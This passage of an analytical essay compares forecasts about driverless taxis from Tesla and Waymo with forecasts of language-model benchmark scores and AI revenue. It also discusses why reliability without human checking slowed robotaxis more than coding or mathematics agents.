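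On its October 2026 earnings call, Tesla set a new date, promising unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Based on the record from 2019 to 2022, Tesla would have about a 15% chance of keeping this promise, which is probably too low now that it runs driverless taxis in several cities. But the promise is much harder to keep than adding another city, because customers will want to drive on streets that Tesla has not selected.

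### Conditions beyond the headline

A contract often requires more than the event people have in mind. Suppose traders had given Tesla an 80% chance of removing the safety monitors from some cars by the end of 2025 and, if it did, a 50% chance of making such rides broadly available by then. A $1 contract that required broad availability would have been worth 40 cents, but someone thinking only of the first driverless ride would have paid 80 cents.

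In Phoenix, almost three years passed between Waymo's first driverless ride in late 2017 and the opening of its service to everyone in October 2020. Anyone who read about the driverless minivans and expected a public service within a year was wrong. The delay has since become much shorter, down to six weeks in San Diego, so a forecast based on Phoenix would now be too pessimistic.

Strict rules make forecasts too high only if traders don't read the rules, and the traders who priced the June 2025 contract at 14% apparently did. Some rules were also looser than the headline suggested, as with the Good Judgment question on Waymo and Polymarket's contract on a driverless Tesla service, so wording can make forecasts too low as well as too high.

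For unsupervised driving, the effect of the contract's strict wording is hard to separate from the effect of reliability. The contract excluded monitors and required broad access, so Tesla needed a car that could drive without help on many more streets and in many more situations. Traders could have read the contract carefully and still been too hopeful if they thought Tesla had to cut its failure rate tenfold when it had to cut it a hundredfold.

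### Waymo's slower start

Reliability best explains the delays at both companies. Arizona did little to hinder Waymo, but the company still took almost three years to go from its first driverless cars to a service open to everyone. Waymo itself seems to have misjudged the pace. In 2018 it made deals for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and 20,000 Jaguars, but it had only about 4,000 cars in October 2026. Karpathy thinks cost is a large part of the reason for the slow growth, because the cars have not been economical to run. That could explain the years after 2020, but it doesn't explain why Waymo kept employees in most of its cars before then.

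Permits and question wording also affected forecasts for both Waymo and Tesla. California delayed Waymo's expansion around the Bay, and the answer to the question about Waymo's 2018 launch depended on what "open to the public" meant. Company announcements had some influence on forecasts about Waymo too, since the Good Judgment crowd settled at 75% soon after Waymo's chief executive described the coming service. But Google's estimate of two to five years for driverless cars on public roads proved about right. Only Tesla had a long series of missed dates from one prominent person.

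Tesla also sells supervised driving software to the public, so its supporters see it drive every day. According to 苏, Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026. If a car would crash every 100,000 miles without supervision, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year has an 89% chance of going the year without having to prevent a crash. If it would crash every 500,000 miles, the chance is 98%. Both owners will probably conclude that their car is ready to drive itself, though only the second car is about as safe as a human driver. Waymo has never sold such software, so few people could form this impression of its cars.

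Waymo, a competitor of Tesla, calls the idea that driver assistance will develop into full self-driving a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Tesla's progress has since weakened that claim. In the week to 18 October, Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, and Musk declared victory over Waymo, which had averaged 406,000 a week from April to June. If Waymo's mileage in Austin then grew by 18%, as it did in California, Waymo would have been driving about 479,000 miles a week there by the summer. Tesla had nearly caught up in one city, about ten months after Musk had expected his cars to reach half the country.

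## Comparison with forecasts of language-model benchmarks

Some forecasters expected driverless taxis too early, while others badly underestimated language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of the language-model forecasts concerned benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems on which developers publish their scores. The contrast suggests that people underestimate what AI can do but expect it to be in use too soon. This pattern fits the forecasts of 2021 and 2022 fairly well, but not those of 2025.

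### Exams, dishes and driving in one bet

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu posted *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to a post that gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached by 1 January 2026. The list included milestones for exams, housework and driving.

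| Milestone | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Average above 80% since March 2023, but unclear for every subject |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | Met by early 2025 |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Unclear |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
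| One training run using 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | Unclear |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at near-human speed | Apparently not met |
| Tesla's software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not met |

Barnett and Besiroglu would lose their bet if at least two milestones were reached. In early 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance of winning. Both had already given up, Barnett in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, because they could see where the scores were heading.

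They had also offered a version with a 2030 deadline, staking $1,000 to win $3,000. That bet is profitable on average for anyone with more than a 25% chance of winning, so they could have offered it while believing that two or more milestones would probably be reached by 2030. Several readers pointed out that the offer was hardly a rejection of the post it responded to.

That post predicted the split in the table quite well. It rated only MMLU and APPS as likely and the two mathematics items as plausible, arguing that driving and handling objects require a far better grasp of the physical world. Barnett replied that he would be baffled if extremely capable AI were close while cars still couldn't drive well and robots couldn't wash dishes.

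Barnett reviewed the milestones later in 2022 and decided he had reasoned poorly about almost all of them, though he still thought he had been right about the robot. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed only routine methods. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and incorrect programs could pass the APPS tests.

Barnett was too hard on himself about Tesla. He wrote that self-driving technology was already quite good and that 100,000 miles isn't very far, since most people drive much further in their lifetime. But Tesla owners' records from mid-2025 showed about one critical error every 340 miles, nearly 300 times as many as the bet allowed. The milestone was also stricter than it looked, because it covered all normal weather and any legal destination in the US, and an error could count just because it would have stopped the car from arriving. His mathematics forecast had been wrong,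 and he seems to have lowered his opinion of his driving forecast along with it.

### Scores that arrived years early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy. The best score on MATH, one of the four, was then 6.9%, and they expected 12.7% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025. That result came out on the day of the deadline, and the forecast would have looked much better if the result had come out a day later.

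The forecasts were also too low on MMLU, at 57.1% against an actual 67.5%, and slightly too low on a video-recognition test. The fourth benchmark was the only one that measured robustness, in this case how well software recognises images altered to fool it. The forecast for that benchmark was too high, at 70.4% against an actual 66.6%.

Part of the error on MATH arose because forecasters extrapolated from a score of 6.9%, which understated what existing models could do. That score came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model, and nobody had trained a larger one on such problems.

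Early scores on new benchmarks often understate what language models can do. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the exam's makers rejected any question that a leading AI model could already answer, and OpenAI's o1 scored only 8% when the exam came out in early 2025. Later models can improve quickly from such a low start because they don't fail on the same questions as earlier models. Car companies, by contrast, give their first public rides on streets that the cars handle well, so early rides make driverless cars look more capable than they are.

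Forecasts improved in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared his own forecasts with those of several groups. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, somewhat above the middle of his forecast for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU, about 72.5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the contest as evidence that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. The first year's results support that claim, but some forecasters had corrected the error by the second year.

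The largest misses come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.

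| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast on the olympiad has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1, while the 59% price on unsupervised driving by Tesla in 2025 scored 0.35. But the four outcomes all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the four forecasting failures were not independent. A run of missed Tesla deadlines is not a set of independent failures either.

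Chatbots now score above 90% on the popular exams of that period, and several AI systems achieved perfect scores at the olympiad in July 2026. By November 2026, AI had helped produce a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, forecasters knew how quickly benchmark scores could rise. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions with the results a year later.

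| Measure at the end of 2025 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

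On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the predictions average 62.5% and the results 69%. The error is much smaller than on MATH in 2022, and not every prediction was too low. The group wasn't typical of the public, since half of its members expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were also somewhat lucky that, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

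Other forecasts for the same year were clearly too high. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, 15 forecasters expected a score of 65.7% on FrontierMath, 25 points above the result. *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on all the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. Those predictions also covered company valuations and computing power, so the 65% doesn't measure capability alone.

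The survey's largest error was its revenue forecast, which was too low. The forecasters started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. They typically expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue grew almost fivefold.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made similar errors. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath but had predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. She noted that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom about AI forecasts.

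For 2026, by contrast, her predictions about capability were mostly too low. In January, the best model could complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and she expected that length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she already thought 24 hours was too conservative. In August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

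AI ran furthest ahead of Cotra's forecasts in mathematics. She had given an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest olympiad problem, and it did. She had given only a 20% chance to a publishable research paper written entirely by AI, and by August AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, although some people doubted that it could write them up well enough. AI did less well on her practical tasks. She couldn't find an AI agent that had organised a child's birthday party from start to finish, which she had given an 80% chance of happening by December. Cotra cautions that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

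### The best score and the whole service

A benchmark forecast usually depends on the highest score that any developer achieves, while most of the driverless contracts named one company. Suppose five developers each have a 30% chance of reaching a certain score by a deadline. If their chances are independent, at least one will succeed with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

or 83%. Now suppose a robotaxi launch requires a reliable car, a permit and a large enough fleet, each with an independent chance of 80%. The chance of having all three is only 0.8³, or 51%. Someone who thinks about a typical developer will therefore be too pessimistic about the benchmark, and someone who thinks only about the car will be too hopeful about the launch. In practice, developers tend to succeed or fail together, and so do the parts of a launch, which makes both errors smaller.

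Developers also don't need permission to publish a score. Many respondents to the 2025 survey thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. The companies reported them anyway, which helps explain why the forecast was 20 points too low. Polymarket traders seem to have made the opposite mistake about Tesla in California by paying too little attention to permits.

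The largest difference is how often the system has to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model tried each question six times. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Given four tries at each question in a group, they always got at least one of the 16 answers right, but the chance of getting all 16 right averaged 85.8%.

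Small differences between models on single tries became large under the stricter test, which required getting a whole group right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single tries, compared with 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but its chance of getting a whole group right was 63.0%, compared with 92.4%. A forecast of single-try scores would have missed most of that 29.4-point gap.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were spread at random, it would get a question right 16 times in a row only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4% of the time because it failed mostly on the same few questions, every time. Predictable failures are much less of a problem for a taxi company than random ones, since the company can keep its cars away from a junction they can never handle. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed,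 and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

The 85.8% doesn't measure how reliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which makes the test unusually hard for AI. Human testers working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models, and nobody tested whether the same person would be right 16 times. The test does show how much a single-try score can overstate a model's consistency, even on easy questions.

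Its results also give some support to the 2022 argument that seeing is harder for AI than exams are. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. But the support is weak because driverless cars use different software and sensors and react to a moving scene.

### Cases for and against the rule

The 2022 tournament is the best evidence for the rule, because its forecasters underestimated AI on all four tests but were far too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Capturing carbon, like running robotaxis, requires a company to build and operate a lot of expensive equipment.

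Epoch AI quotes a similar rule from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become impressive at the rate optimists expect but useful only at the rate sceptics expect. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. That exception is serious because revenue is the survey's most direct measure of whether people find the models useful enough to pay for.

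Errors of all four kinds are easy to find once the driverless forecasts are included.

| | Forecast too low | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | MATH in 2022; olympiad gold in 2025; Cybench in 2025 | Altered images in 2022; SWE-bench Verified in 2025; Metaculus on FrontierMath in 2025 |
| How soon people use a technology | AI revenue in 2025; level 3 cars on sale; Waymo's metro areas in January 2025 | Self-driving ride service by 2018; Tesla's unsupervised driving in 2025; carbon capture in 2024 |

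The table shows that the rule has too many exceptions to be used for adjusting forecasts. Raising every capability forecast for 2025 would have made the SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath forecasts worse, and lowering every forecast of use would have made the underestimate of AI revenue growth even larger. The table can't show which kind of error is most common, because its cases are neither a random sample nor independent.

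Coding agents, which write and change software with little guidance, are the clearest case of fast adoption. AI Futures Project quotes a September 2025 report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $500 million a year, with usage up more than tenfold in three months. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted in *AI 2027*, which was too optimistic about most other things.

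These products differ from a robotaxi in two ways that help explain the different results. A software company can serve a new customer without sending a car to another city, although it needs more computing power. The customer can also read the answer or test the code before relying on it. In that respect, a chatbot is more like Tesla's supervised driving software, which also spread quickly while a person was there to catch the mistakes.

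A better rule might therefore be that forecasters are too hopeful about products that must work without anyone checking them. This fits the Tesla contracts and the 2016 ride-service question, but forecasters were too pessimistic about Waymo, whose cars also run with nobody watching them. The Good Judgment crowd gave its 2018 launch only a 15% chance, and the range Manifold traders thought most likely for its number of metro areas in 2025 was too low.

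### Will reliability slow other uses of AI?

Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on driverless taxis in ten cities, warns against drawing general lessons from cars. In his account of those bets, he argues that driving depends unusually on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and the driver's main job is to avoid a mistake in the rare dangerous ones. Most work is different, he writes. Software engineers, for example, can think carefully and test their code rather than make a long series of snap decisions that they can't check. He also thinks that exceptional moments in other jobs are more often opportunities than potential accidents.

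His argument matters a lot for long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it can correct nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm, its chance of finishing without an uncorrected mistake is about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰). A car that has driven into the wrong lane may not have time to correct the mistake.

Kelly and colleagues are less hopeful about other uses. They argue that people can hand over many automated or critical tasks only if they are confident the model won't fail, and that one basic slip can ruin a task with many steps. They also cite 2026 research that found agents' consistency had improved more slowly than their accuracy. One of Christiano's readers similarly expected AI to work as an assistant long before it could replace a person, because self-driving had shown how large the gap between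 supervised and unsupervised use can be.

The record of 2025 suggests that each side is right about different kinds of work. *AI 2027* predicted that personal-assistant agents, which might order food or edit a budget, would struggle to find many users, and AI Futures Project judges that they did. But it thinks coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected, and their use grew very fast. Code is easy to test, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change, whereas an assistant that orders the wrong food or emails the wrong person leaves somebody else to deal with the mistake.

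Mathematics supports Christiano's view even more strongly. An AI system can fail a hundred times at a proof and still succeed if a computer can verify the attempt that works. In Kelly and colleagues' terms, mathematicians need only one success, whereas a taxi passenger needs every trip to go well. This helps explain how AI could prove famous theorems in the same year that Tesla was still cautiously adding driverless cars in a few cities.

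Reliability is also improving, at least on easy questions. GPT-6 Astra failed to get all 16 answers right in 16.6% of cases, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in 7.6%. Claude Fable's failure rate fell from 50.3% to 26.3% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. If agents improve as quickly on long tasks, unreliability will delay them much less than it delayed driverless cars.

Cotra's event-planning forecasts are a useful test because a party, unlike a robotaxi launch, needs no permit or fleet of cars. In January 2026 she gave AI a 20% chance of organising a 100-guest wedding by the end of the year, and in August she thought it was still far from doing so. She expected agents' poor reliability and judgement to cause serious trouble in a project of that size. It is less clear whether agents can plan a birthday party, because they may already be able to, but only with more setup and expense than a parent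 would accept.
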